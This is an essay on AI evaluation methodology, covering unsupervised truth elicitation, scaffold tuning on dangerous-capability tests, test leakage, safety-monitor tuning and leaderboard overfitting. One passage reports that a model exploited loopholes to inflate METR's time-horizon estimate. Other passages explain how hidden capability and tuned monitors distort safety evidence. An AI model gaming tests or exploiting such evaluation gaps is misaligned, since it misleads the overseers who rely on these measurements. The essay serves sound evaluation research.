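A label-free method can also benefit from labels that somebody used to prepare its data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets make such methods look better than they are. In those datasets, truth is the most noticeable difference between examples, the training set contains equal numbers of true and false claims, and every claim has a definite answer. They removed each of these advantages in turn. They tested label-free methods as well as probes trained to compare the sizes of numbers, an easy task with known answers, in the hope that the probes would also work on harder tasks.

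They added distractions to solutions of maths problems to make truth less noticeable. When the prompt described a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, it fell by less than 5 points with extra punctuation and by less than 2 with a change of tense. Statements about politics needed no added distraction because they already had a political leaning. When asked whether such a statement was factually correct, almost every method gave answers that matched the statement's leaning better than its truth. The only exceptions were probes that combined many directions in the activations.

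Ordinary benchmarks can contain similar distractions by accident. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) separated right from wrong answers in the two-answer version of TruthfulQA with 68.9% accuracy, using only six surface features such as length and the number of negations. This is a flaw in the benchmark, not leakage through choices, but a method that looks for any consistent pattern could benefit from it.

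Compared with training on a balanced set of maths solutions, CCS did significantly worse when all the solutions were correct, but as well or better when all were wrong. The second result surprised Canavan and colleagues. CCS normally subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and does the same for the "No" copies, to remove the difference between the two words. If every solution is wrong, every "Yes" copy is false, so the subtraction should also remove information about truth.

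A test closer to a real safety task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe, as most real data would be. None of the label-free methods exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. With the 8B model, CCS could reach 0.75 if its training set was balanced. Balancing the set would require finding and labeling enough malicious commands, and those labels should count toward the data budget even though CCS isn't trained on them.

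To test how methods handle claims without a definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths solutions with political opinions. A good method would give strong scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. They measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths, where 50% means that a method is about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well (AUROC above 0.8), but all of them stayed below 60% on this measure. A benchmark without the opinions would not have revealed this overconfidence.

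Combining many probes, or mixing CCS with training on the easy task, helped in some of these tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues also used labels to choose the better sign for the label-free probes, and they used the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems. Choosing the sign this way can only have raised the scores, so the failures they found are, if anything, understated. The effect of the layer choice is less clear, because a layer that suits CCS on one dataset may lower the scores of other probes on other datasets.

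## Prompts and agent scaffolds tuned on dangerous-capability tasks

Tuning a lie detector on extra labels makes it look better than it is. In a test for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network, too little tuning can be the worse mistake, because it makes the model look safer than it is. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because it misread an unclear instruction, lacked a tool or ran out of budget. Anyone who later uses the model for harm can fix the last three problems.

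These problems can hide a lot of ability. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), elicitation can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute five to twenty times would. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in UK AISI's simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. Flaws in the test itself can also hide ability. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which agents handle flight bookings for simulated customers. They found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% in how often agents solved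 a task in all five attempts.

### Two suites of tasks

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, published elicitation guidelines when GPT-4 was still a natural reference model. Under the guidelines, the evaluator needs a development suite of tasks to tune on and a test suite for the final score. METR wants this score to reflect what someone could get out of the model with moderate extra work, without the evaluator having to do all of that work.

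The evaluator first gives the model the basics: some fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, a command line, room to reason before acting, and a way to manage tasks too long for it to take in at once. The evaluator then runs the agent on the development suite, reads the failures and sorts them into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | On the development suite | On the test suite |
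|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it | Fix it here too |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try in good faith to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it without fitting the agent to these tasks, or decide to treat it as spurious | Leave it, unless the evaluator decided to treat it as spurious |

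The evaluator repeats this until no spurious failures remain and the major causes of failure are gone. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, the evaluator may stop after dealing with the five biggest causes. The agent then attempts the test suite. The evaluator reads every run that fell short and deals with spurious failures by rerunning the task, continuing from the point of failure or counting the run as a success.

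This last step uses the test tasks to change the result, and it can only raise the score. METR is much stricter about removing successes. An evaluator who suspects that the model memorized a task needs specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, not just a high score. METR worries that people will game an evaluation by explaining successes away, which is a reasonable concern when a developer tests a model it wants to release. But the last step also relies on the evaluator's judgement. METR counts a failure as spurious only if its fix should work for nearly any task, so a patch that helps with only one website is a trade-off, even if it looks like a bug fix.

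If the development score is much higher than the test score, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two suites, the evaluators may have overfitted the agent to the development tasks. METR suggests also testing a less closely fitted version to see whether the fitting has lowered the test score. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team tries to find one.

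METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. METR also allows an evaluator to run several versions of an agent and keep the best, but does not specify which suite to use for that comparison, and using the test suite would be oracle selection.

UK AISI's protocol is a checklist for running elicitation as an experiment. Researchers establish a baseline, decide what type of analysis they are doing, run a pilot and guard against data leakage. They then look for egregious failures, check that the model has suitable tools and try prompting techniques that might help. They also report techniques that failed, which UK AISI hopes will save colleagues from repeating the work. Those reports also show how many options were tried before one was selected, which is needed to estimate selection noise. Official guidance from the International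 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), describes tuning on the data used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

### How far a scaffold moves the score

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered the hypotheses, then tested five models on the same questions under three scaffolds. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each.

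The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. Planner-Actor-Rater gives the same model the roles of planning, carrying out the steps and reviewing progress. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. For each model, the table gives the difference between the best and worst scaffold in percentage points, leaving out attempts that failed because of a software fault.

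| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the harder questions, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Opus was the strongest of the three Claude models and had the largest gap between the two scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models.

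The 28-point gap for Opus falls to 14 if the attempts that hit the software fault count as failures. ReAct also had different tools (an interactive browser instead of web search, and no text editor), which may explain part of the gap. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, yet Gemini scored 75% on Level 2 with Planner-Actor-Rater and 86% with planner-then-executor. Starace switched off every model's reasoning mode, partly because of cost, so the gaps could differ in normal use.

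Even if the three scaffolds are equally good, luck will produce some gap between the best and worst scores. With 86 questions and a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 between the scaffolds' errors, that gap would be roughly 3 to 5 points. GPT-5.5's six-point gap is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but luck cannot explain the gaps of 17 and 28 points.

Starace also cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. The effect of elicitation seems to depend on what the benchmark measures. Starace cites a large study of safety benchmarks that found only small scaffold effects once the researchers kept the question format the same.

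Simple changes to the prompt and scaffold can matter as much as a new design. In another 2026 experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems a hidden judge would score highly. The agent could request scores, or labels, for sample poems up to a fixed budget. The researchers added a short note with general advice on how to search and an assurance that near-perfect scores were possible. They also changed the scaffold so that whenever the agent submitted its answer, a fresh agent took over with a summary of the work so far. Together, these changes roughly doubled the final score at every budget tested. For GPT-5.5 with 1,000 labels, the assurance alone raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412 on the experiment's scale.

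By default, the agents gave up early, and telling them to work harder did not solve this. In 13 of 15 runs with that instruction, the agent eventually claimed that it had run out of ideas or reached a plateau, with more than half of its labels left on average. An evaluator who used the default setup would have mistaken the agents' early stopping for a lack of ability.

The agent also learned from the assurance that the achievable score was around 9 on the judge's scale and that 4 was far from the best. The researchers knew this about their own tasks, but someone with a new task might not. The researchers also compared their prompts and scaffolds on the same five hidden judges they used for the main result, and they did not count the labels used in those comparisons toward each run's label budget. The improvement is too large to be mostly luck, but some of it may come from tuning that would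 not carry over to tasks the researchers know less about.

### Test tasks inside the scaffold

A scaffold can also contain tasks from the test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, including TAU-bench Airline, the flight-booking test that Kirgis and colleagues later examined. For that benchmark, they used the few-shot agent from its official code repository. Some of the worked examples in the agent's prompt were test tasks.

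Kapoor and colleagues found the leak by using a language model to search the agents' logs for odd behaviour, but only after spending about $1,000 on the runs. They withdrew every result obtained with the scaffold. Switching to a new model would not have helped, because the leak was in the prompt and not in any model's training data.

Kapoor and colleagues considered the scores meaningless, but did not measure how much the leak had raised them. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) lists scores from archived runs on 41 of the 50 tasks, for the leaky scaffold and for another scaffold written for the same benchmark, which has the model call tools without worked examples. Averaged over the nine models that ran under both, the leaky scaffold scored 42% and the other 39%. GPT-4.1 did far better with the leaky scaffold (51% compared with 29%), but DeepSeek V3 did far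 worse (22% compared with 38%). The scaffolds differ in other ways, so these differences do not measure the effect of the leak, but they do show that nobody could have found the leak by looking for suspiciously high scores.

The same leaderboard contained an error in the opposite direction. A general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points below the tool-calling one on these tasks. Liu found that it often ended conversations in a way that never triggered the grader, so nearly half of its attempts counted as failures without being graded. Grading these attempts raised the scaffold's accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that pass if the agent leaves the database unchanged, but accuracy on tasks that require a change still rose from 28% to 33%. METR calls such cases spurious failures. An evaluator who used the published score to argue that a model was harmless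 would have understated the model's ability.

Leaks were easy to introduce because many benchmarks had no held-out set. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reviewed 17 agent benchmarks. Seven had no held-out set or stated plan for one, and only five had or planned one that suited the benchmark's intended claims. A benchmark for one narrow task only needs to hold out new examples of that task, but one for general web browsing should hold out whole tasks, such as those on websites the agent's developers have never seen.

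The paper's main example is STeP, which was then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. STeP scored 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. To find a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for example, STeP added a fixed ending to the web address. This was legitimate, since the developers wanted an agent for tasks known in advance. But the score gave little indication of how STeP would do on a new website, or on a familiar one after a redesign.

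The rules of Terminal-Bench, a more recent benchmark of command-line work, prohibit this. Its *leaderboard integrity update* defines cheating to include giving an agent task-specific information. The team checks submissions for suspicious configurations and runs a second agent over the successful attempts to look for exploits. The rule clearly covers a copied answer, but it is less clear whether it covers general-sounding advice that a developer wrote after reading fifty failed attempts.

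### When tuning on the test is the cautious choice

A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous covers every scaffold an attacker might use, so it is natural to give the model every advantage. An evaluator who tunes freely on the test tasks and still gets a low score has stronger evidence than one who tried a single prompt. The tuning advantage, which misleads in a few-shot claim, is exactly what this evaluator wants to measure. Selection noise also errs on the safe side. For a fixed list $A$ of scaffolds,

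$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a\in A}\hat f(a)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{a\in A} f(a)$$

where $f(a)$ is again the true success rate and $\hat f(a)$ the measured one. The best score is therefore, on average, at least as high as the true success rate of the best scaffold on the list. A sealed test set has the opposite bias. An evaluator who picks a scaffold on development tasks will sometimes pick the wrong one, so its average score on fresh tasks is at most the true rate of the best scaffold and usually a little lower.

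Holding tasks back from tuning is also expensive when experts have to write them. Suppose an evaluator has 20 tasks and the model solves none. With 95% confidence, its success rate on tasks of this kind is below 14%. If the evaluator instead uses 15 tasks for tuning and the model fails the other five, the result rules out only rates above 45%. The two errors also have very different consequences, since an overestimate may delay a product and an underestimate may put a dangerous model on the market.

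This argument works only if the score stays low. Suppose 20 scaffolds all have a true success rate of 10% on 20 tasks and their errors are independent. The best one will score about 24% on average. If the developer has promised extra precautions at 20%, there is a 94% chance that at least one scaffold will trigger them. The cautious error then becomes a false alarm, and after a few of those a company may stop taking the test seriously. METR's time-horizon estimates measure the length of the tasks an agent can complete by how long a person would need for them. According to OpenAI, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 was first about 13 hours, then about six once reviewers discounted successes in which the model had exploited loopholes. The model's behaviour, rather than tuning, inflated the first estimate, but the case still shows why someone should check a high score before acting on it.

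Tuning on the test tasks can also produce a scaffold that fits those tasks but does little to bring out the model's general ability. Fixed procedures like STeP's raise the score on the tasks they were written for but don't help on other websites. Writing them also takes time away from improving memory or tools, which would help on all tasks. The resulting score is too high for the test tasks but may still understate the wider capability. A low score on 20 heavily tuned tasks therefore does not prove that the model would fail at a slightly different attack.

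The formula also covers only the scaffolds on the list. Even weeks of tuning ReAct's prompts might not have brought Opus to the 84% it reached with Planner-Actor-Rater. OpenAI therefore recommends that reports call a score a lower bound if it was still rising when the evaluator stopped. A developer can also exploit the argument by trying a few weak scaffolds on the test tasks and presenting the best result as a cautious estimate.

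A sensible compromise is to record a score before tuning on the test tasks, then tune on them and report both scores. Two low scores make a stronger case for safety than either alone. If only the tuned score is high, the evaluator can try the tuned scaffold on a few new tasks to find out whether tuning brought out an ability or only fitted the scaffold to the test tasks.

### Safeguards and attackers with few examples

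Tuning a safeguard on the test cases is dangerous because it makes the safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose a monitor truly catches 90% of harmful agent runs, and its developers test 20 equally good versions on the same 100 harmful runs and report the best one. If the versions' errors are independent, the best will appear to catch about 95%, which halves the apparent number of missed runs. Strengthening the test attacks, by contrast, makes the safeguard look worse. A report on a safeguard should therefore state how much tuning went into both the safeguard and the attacks. OpenAI advises testing against the strongest attack that is credible for the kind of attacker in question, within a defined budget.

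A claim about what a weak attacker can do may be wrong if the evaluators used more data than the attacker would have. Suppose a report warns that someone with ten worked examples could get a model to carry out a certain kind of fraud. If the evaluators chose the prompt and scaffold by scoring them on 200 tasks with known answers, they used at least 210 examples, and their result shows what a well-equipped team can do. An attacker with ten examples might do much worse, or might do just as well if one of the evaluators publishes the scaffold.

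UK AISI's protocol uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. To represent an attacker with ten examples, an evaluator could give a separate team ten examples and no access to the other tasks, then score the team's finished agent once. Heavy elicitation on all 200 tasks is relevant to a different risk, that a government might obtain the model's weights.

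### Comparing two models

When an evaluator compares two models, a scaffold that suits one can handicap the other even if nobody intended it. Write $a_A$ for model A's best scaffold and $a_B$ for model B's. If both models run in A's scaffold, A's lead is

$$f_A(a_A)-f_B(a_A)=\underbrace{f_A(a_A)-f_B(a_B)}_{\text{each in its best scaffold}}+\underbrace{f_B(a_B)-f_B(a_A)}_{\text{handicap of B}}$$

Starace's results on the harder GAIA questions illustrate this. With Planner-Actor-Rater, Opus leads Gemini by 84% to 75%. But Gemini does best with planner-then-executor, where it scores 86%, which is 11 points above its Planner-Actor-Rater score and two points above Opus's. Opus's nine-point lead therefore depends on using a scaffold that doesn't suit Gemini. Under ReAct, Gemini leads by about 13 points. These figures exclude attempts that hit the software fault, which affected only the Claude models.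 If those attempts count as failures, Gemini leads under all three scaffolds, so we can't tell from this example which model is better.

A scaffold that suits one model can badly hurt another's performance. Planner-then-executor was Gemini's best scaffold on the harder questions but Haiku's worst on the easier ones. Haiku scored 22.6% with it, 23 points below its best, counting all failed attempts. Kapoor and colleagues saw a similar split on a web-browsing benchmark, where Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Neither paper reports tuning these scaffolds on the benchmark for a particular model. Deliberate tuning for one model could easily put others at a larger disadvantage.

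A developer's announcement often compares the score of its own carefully tuned model with a competitor's published score. Independent evaluators can also spread their effort unevenly. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper and did lighter elicitation for the rest. That is understandable when new models appear every few weeks, but part of the gap between two models' results may come from METR's uneven effort.

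OpenAI advised in 2026 that evaluators choose the harness, its word for the scaffold and everything around it, according to the claim they want to support. To find out how much a model can do, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user might reasonably build. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and run both in one shared harness or a small set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. If each model gets its own optimized setup, they should report the result as a comparison of whole systems. OpenAI thinks a custom harness for every model and task would bring out the most ability but be impractical.

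A small set of harnesses is better than a single shared one if the evaluator has the budget, because a low score in a single harness could reflect either a weak model or a poor match between model and harness. The evaluator could, for example, run each model in all three of Starace's scaffolds and use its best score. When two models are compared this way, both scores would contain some selection noise, but it would be of roughly similar size and would partly cancel out.

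OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for coding agents. This would be convenient, but OpenAI's models may well be better suited to it than competitors' models are. Kirgis and colleagues also note that providers' post-training can make their models perform worse in open-source scaffolds. At minimum, a comparison that relies on Codex CLI should include a second harness from another developer.

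*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses runs from all nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing because they are expensive to run, so the data only partly separate the effects of models from those of scaffolds. Starace cites a reassuring result from a study of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing scaffolds made agents' exact scores harder to predict but left their rank order stable. A leaderboard may therefore rank agents fairly well even if its scores are poor estimates of what any model can do at its best.

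## Repeated use of one test set by developers and leaderboards

Thousands of developers may work with a popular test set over many years. Most of them look up which methods scored well, copy the best one, change something and test again. Statisticians call this adaptivity, meaning that each attempt depends on earlier scores. It turns a test set into a validation set even if nobody ever trains a model on it.

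Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, define adaptivity with a short formula. Let $a_t$ be the $t$-th attempt, $H_{t-1}$ the list of all earlier attempts with their scores, and $g$ the rule by which a developer decides what to try next. Then

$$a_t=g(H_{t-1})$$

If $g$ doesn't depend on the scores, the developer could have written down every attempt in advance, and the only bias comes from reporting the best one. If it does, the bias can grow much faster.

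### Guessing with feedback

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. Someone who knows nothing about the subject fills in 100 answer sheets by flipping a coin and learns each sheet's score. Every sheet has an expected score of 50%, but the best one will score about 63% by luck.

The guesser can do better by using the other scores too. About 46 of the sheets will score above 50%, with an average of about 54%. If the guesser answers each question with the majority answer from those sheets, the resulting sheet will score about 72%. Blum and Hardt call this a boosting attack.

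| Random answer sheets | Score of the best sheet | Score of the majority vote | Either one on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59% | 60% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 72% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 97% | 50% |

Voting produces a bias that grows faster with the number of attempts than picking the best sheet does, because the vote adds up a little luck from every sheet in it instead of using one lucky result. With $k$ attempts on $n$ items, the bias from picking the best of a fixed list grows roughly like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, while the bias from the vote grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ until the score is nearly perfect.

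Counting the possible outcomes gives the same growth rate, apart from a factor that depends on the size of the test. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that a test with $n$ items has $n+1$ possible scores, so the last of $k$ attempts can take up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ different forms. Russo and Zou's limit on the bias grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number, and so roughly with $\sqrt{k}$.

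Many real competitors combine the models that scored best, which works in a similar way to the coin-flipping method. Some also tune directly on the leaderboard. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, scores submissions on a public part of the hidden test labels during a contest and uses a private part for the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest about detecting the Higgs boson, with almost 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth in the final ranking.

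### Why the harm was smaller than people feared

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, from CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet, for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

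This looked like the damage that adaptivity should cause, but a drop can have other causes. Write $S$ for the old test set, $S'$ for the new one, and $D$ and $D'$ for the endless supplies of images from which they come. A classifier's loss of accuracy then has three parts:

$$\mathrm{acc}_S-\mathrm{acc}_{S'}=\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}_S-\mathrm{acc}_D}_{\text{adaptivity}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}_D-\mathrm{acc}_{D'}}_{\text{different images}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}_{D'}-\mathrm{acc}_{S'}}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

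The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, so sampling error could account for only about one point of the drop in accuracy. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared earlier and later classifiers. Later classifiers came out of more rounds of tuning, so they should have lost more accuracy if adaptivity had caused the drop, but they lost less. On ImageNet, accuracy on the new images was close to $1.11$ times accuracy on the old ones minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was 1.7 points. The order of the classifiers hardly changed.

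Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images from their candidate pool, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. Better classifiers may cope better with hard images, which could partly mask the effect of adaptivity. But adaptivity clearly did not produce most of the apparent progress.

Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it usually divides the hidden labels into public and private parts at random. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average public and private scores were within two points of each other, with no tendency for the public score to be higher. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest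 of these competitions, one of which had 35,000 submissions, the public and private scores differed by about one point at most, and in one competition the private scores were higher.

One explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that the models make many of the same mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their errors were independent, this figure would have been 62%. The difference corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the selection noise from picking the best of a fixed list by more than a third. Classifiers from large automatic searches on CIFAR-10 were also very similar.

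Developers' habits may also have limited overfitting to the test set. Blum and Hardt note that someone who only checks whether a new attempt clearly beats the previous best learns little from each score. Their proposed leaderboard, the Ladder, is based on the same idea.

### What small safety tests lack

The ImageNet test set that researchers tuned on has 50,000 images, and its size matters more for keeping scores accurate than the similarity of the models. Mania and colleagues calculated that one could test 257,397 classifiers on it, all fixed in advance, and still be 95% sure that every score was within one point of the truth. Taking the models' similarity into account raised that number about fourfold.

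The same calculation gives a much weaker guarantee for a safety benchmark with 400 items, the size of HarmBench. A tolerance of one point would require about 7,000 items even for a single model. With a tolerance of five points, the guarantee covers only two models.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptivity. Their study provides little evidence about much smaller tests, because they treated the few such competitions with large gaps between public and private scores as outliers. One had 90 public test items, and two others had 100 and 209 private ones. Their reason was that the gaps shrank among the very best submissions, which adaptivity would not explain. But with so few items, noise could easily hide a moderate amount of adaptivity.

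Safety tests also tend to have fewer possible answers. Mania and colleagues cite evidence that having many classes limits the damage from reusing a test set. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while a detector of lies or harmful requests usually has two, as in the coin-flip example. Similarity between the detectors being compared may also do little to limit the damage if they are, for example, probes on distant layers.

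Incentives may matter as much as statistics. A Kaggle competitor who fits the public labels too closely risks losing the prize, because Kaggle uses the private labels to pick the winner. A company that announces a benchmark score usually faces no second test and benefits from the announced score itself.

Although safety benchmarks have gone through far fewer attempts than ImageNet, a small test can become unreliable without years of use because much of the selection noise comes from the first few attempts.

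### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from two million of these comparisons. They found some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants of their models and could then publish only the best one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that read images. They found no private variants from academic labs.

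These counts show how much opportunity there was for selection, but not how much selection raised any score, because the private scores remained secret. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain instead, but their paper reports it inconsistently. The summary of findings gives about 100 points for ten variants, while the description of the simulation gives about 50 points for 20. The variants' measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 points to produce the second.

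They also ran a small experiment on the real leaderboard with models from Cohere, the company where several of them worked. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread in the simulation arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the gain. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes. It adds that the bias fades as new visitors vote on the released model, that any provider may test variants, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It also argues that helping companies find their best model is good.

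LMArena is probably right about how much luck can raise the best score. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly six points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high, close to LMArena's figure. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is also unsurprising, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a provider who could publish the higher score would still benefit from that noise.

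If votes from before a model's release still count toward its score, new votes remove selection noise more slowly than LMArena's reply suggests. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. A model with 3,000 earlier votes would have 5,000 in total at that point, so its score would still have 60% of the original selection noise.

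The larger disagreement is about the tuning advantage. The two different versions were 38 points apart, a little more than twice the standard error of the difference, so one was probably better at winning votes. Collecting new votes would not remove that advantage, and a developer who tested only one variant would not have it. Willison complained that LMArena's first reply did not address the choice among unpublished variants. That choice also hides how good a developer's typical model is.

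A variant that wins more votes may not be better at anything else. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the size of the gain may not carry over to human voters. The experiment also tested the effect of training, not of choosing among finished models. Still, it suggests that developers can raise a model's score on this kind of test without making the model better in general.

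### Private benchmarks and saturation

Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but developers who keep receiving scores can still adapt their models to the test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks to see whether secrecy at least keeps them useful for longer. It counted a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguished the best models. Nearly half were highly saturated, and private benchmarks were not meaningfully less saturated than public ones.

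The study included only four private benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Saturation also doesn't measure leakage, since a clean benchmark saturates when several models learn to do nearly everything it tests, and a leaky one can remain unsaturated if one developer tunes on it much harder than the others. Ganhotra reports that the top score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise alone isn't enough to determine how much came from better models, contamination or adaptive tuning.

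The way Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation also matters. With $s_1$ and $s_5$ as the scores of the best and fifth-best models, their index is

$$S=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. They calculated it as if a test with $n$ items had only $\sqrt n$, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the analysis. Suppose the top model gets 90% on a 10,000-item test and the fifth gets 88%. The index is then 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With the real number of items, it would be practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues report that this change would leave the order of the benchmarks largely intact but would keep only 18% of them in the same category.

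Their results suggest that secrecy alone does not reliably keep the best models distinguishable. They also found more saturation among older benchmarks, and think repeated optimization against a fixed target may be one reason. However, the raw age trend was not statistically significant, and they acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause.

### Rankings and safety thresholds

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote three of the studies above, argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the scores. The ranking on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with the one on ImageNet, which also holds on many other datasets. When researchers built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of noisy web images, and trained the main ImageNet-era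 designs on it from scratch, they got the same ranking but different accuracies.

Hardt is less confident about language models. Their training data differ in ways that outsiders cannot check, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. One remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same practice data before comparing them. Many benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can change the order of the top models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes Hardt as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

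Rankings of agents can fail for more mundane reasons, such as errors in the tests or coarse scoring. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the error introduced by the benchmark's tests. On ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests, the ten best agents had different contest scores but tied when Hu recorded only whether they beat the median human.

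A reliable ranking can help a safety team choose between two monitors, but the team needs absolute scores to decide whether the better monitor catches enough attacks, or whether a model is capable enough to need extra precautions. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* similarly argues that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use.

The ImageNet results show that a threshold can fail badly even when the ranking of models holds. Suppose a regulator had required 75% accuracy. At least 30 of the classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested would have passed on the old images, but none would have passed on the new ones, where the best scored 72.2%. Adaptivity probably had little to do with this, but a regulator who relied on the old scores would still have been wrong. On a small safety test, adaptivity could add further error.

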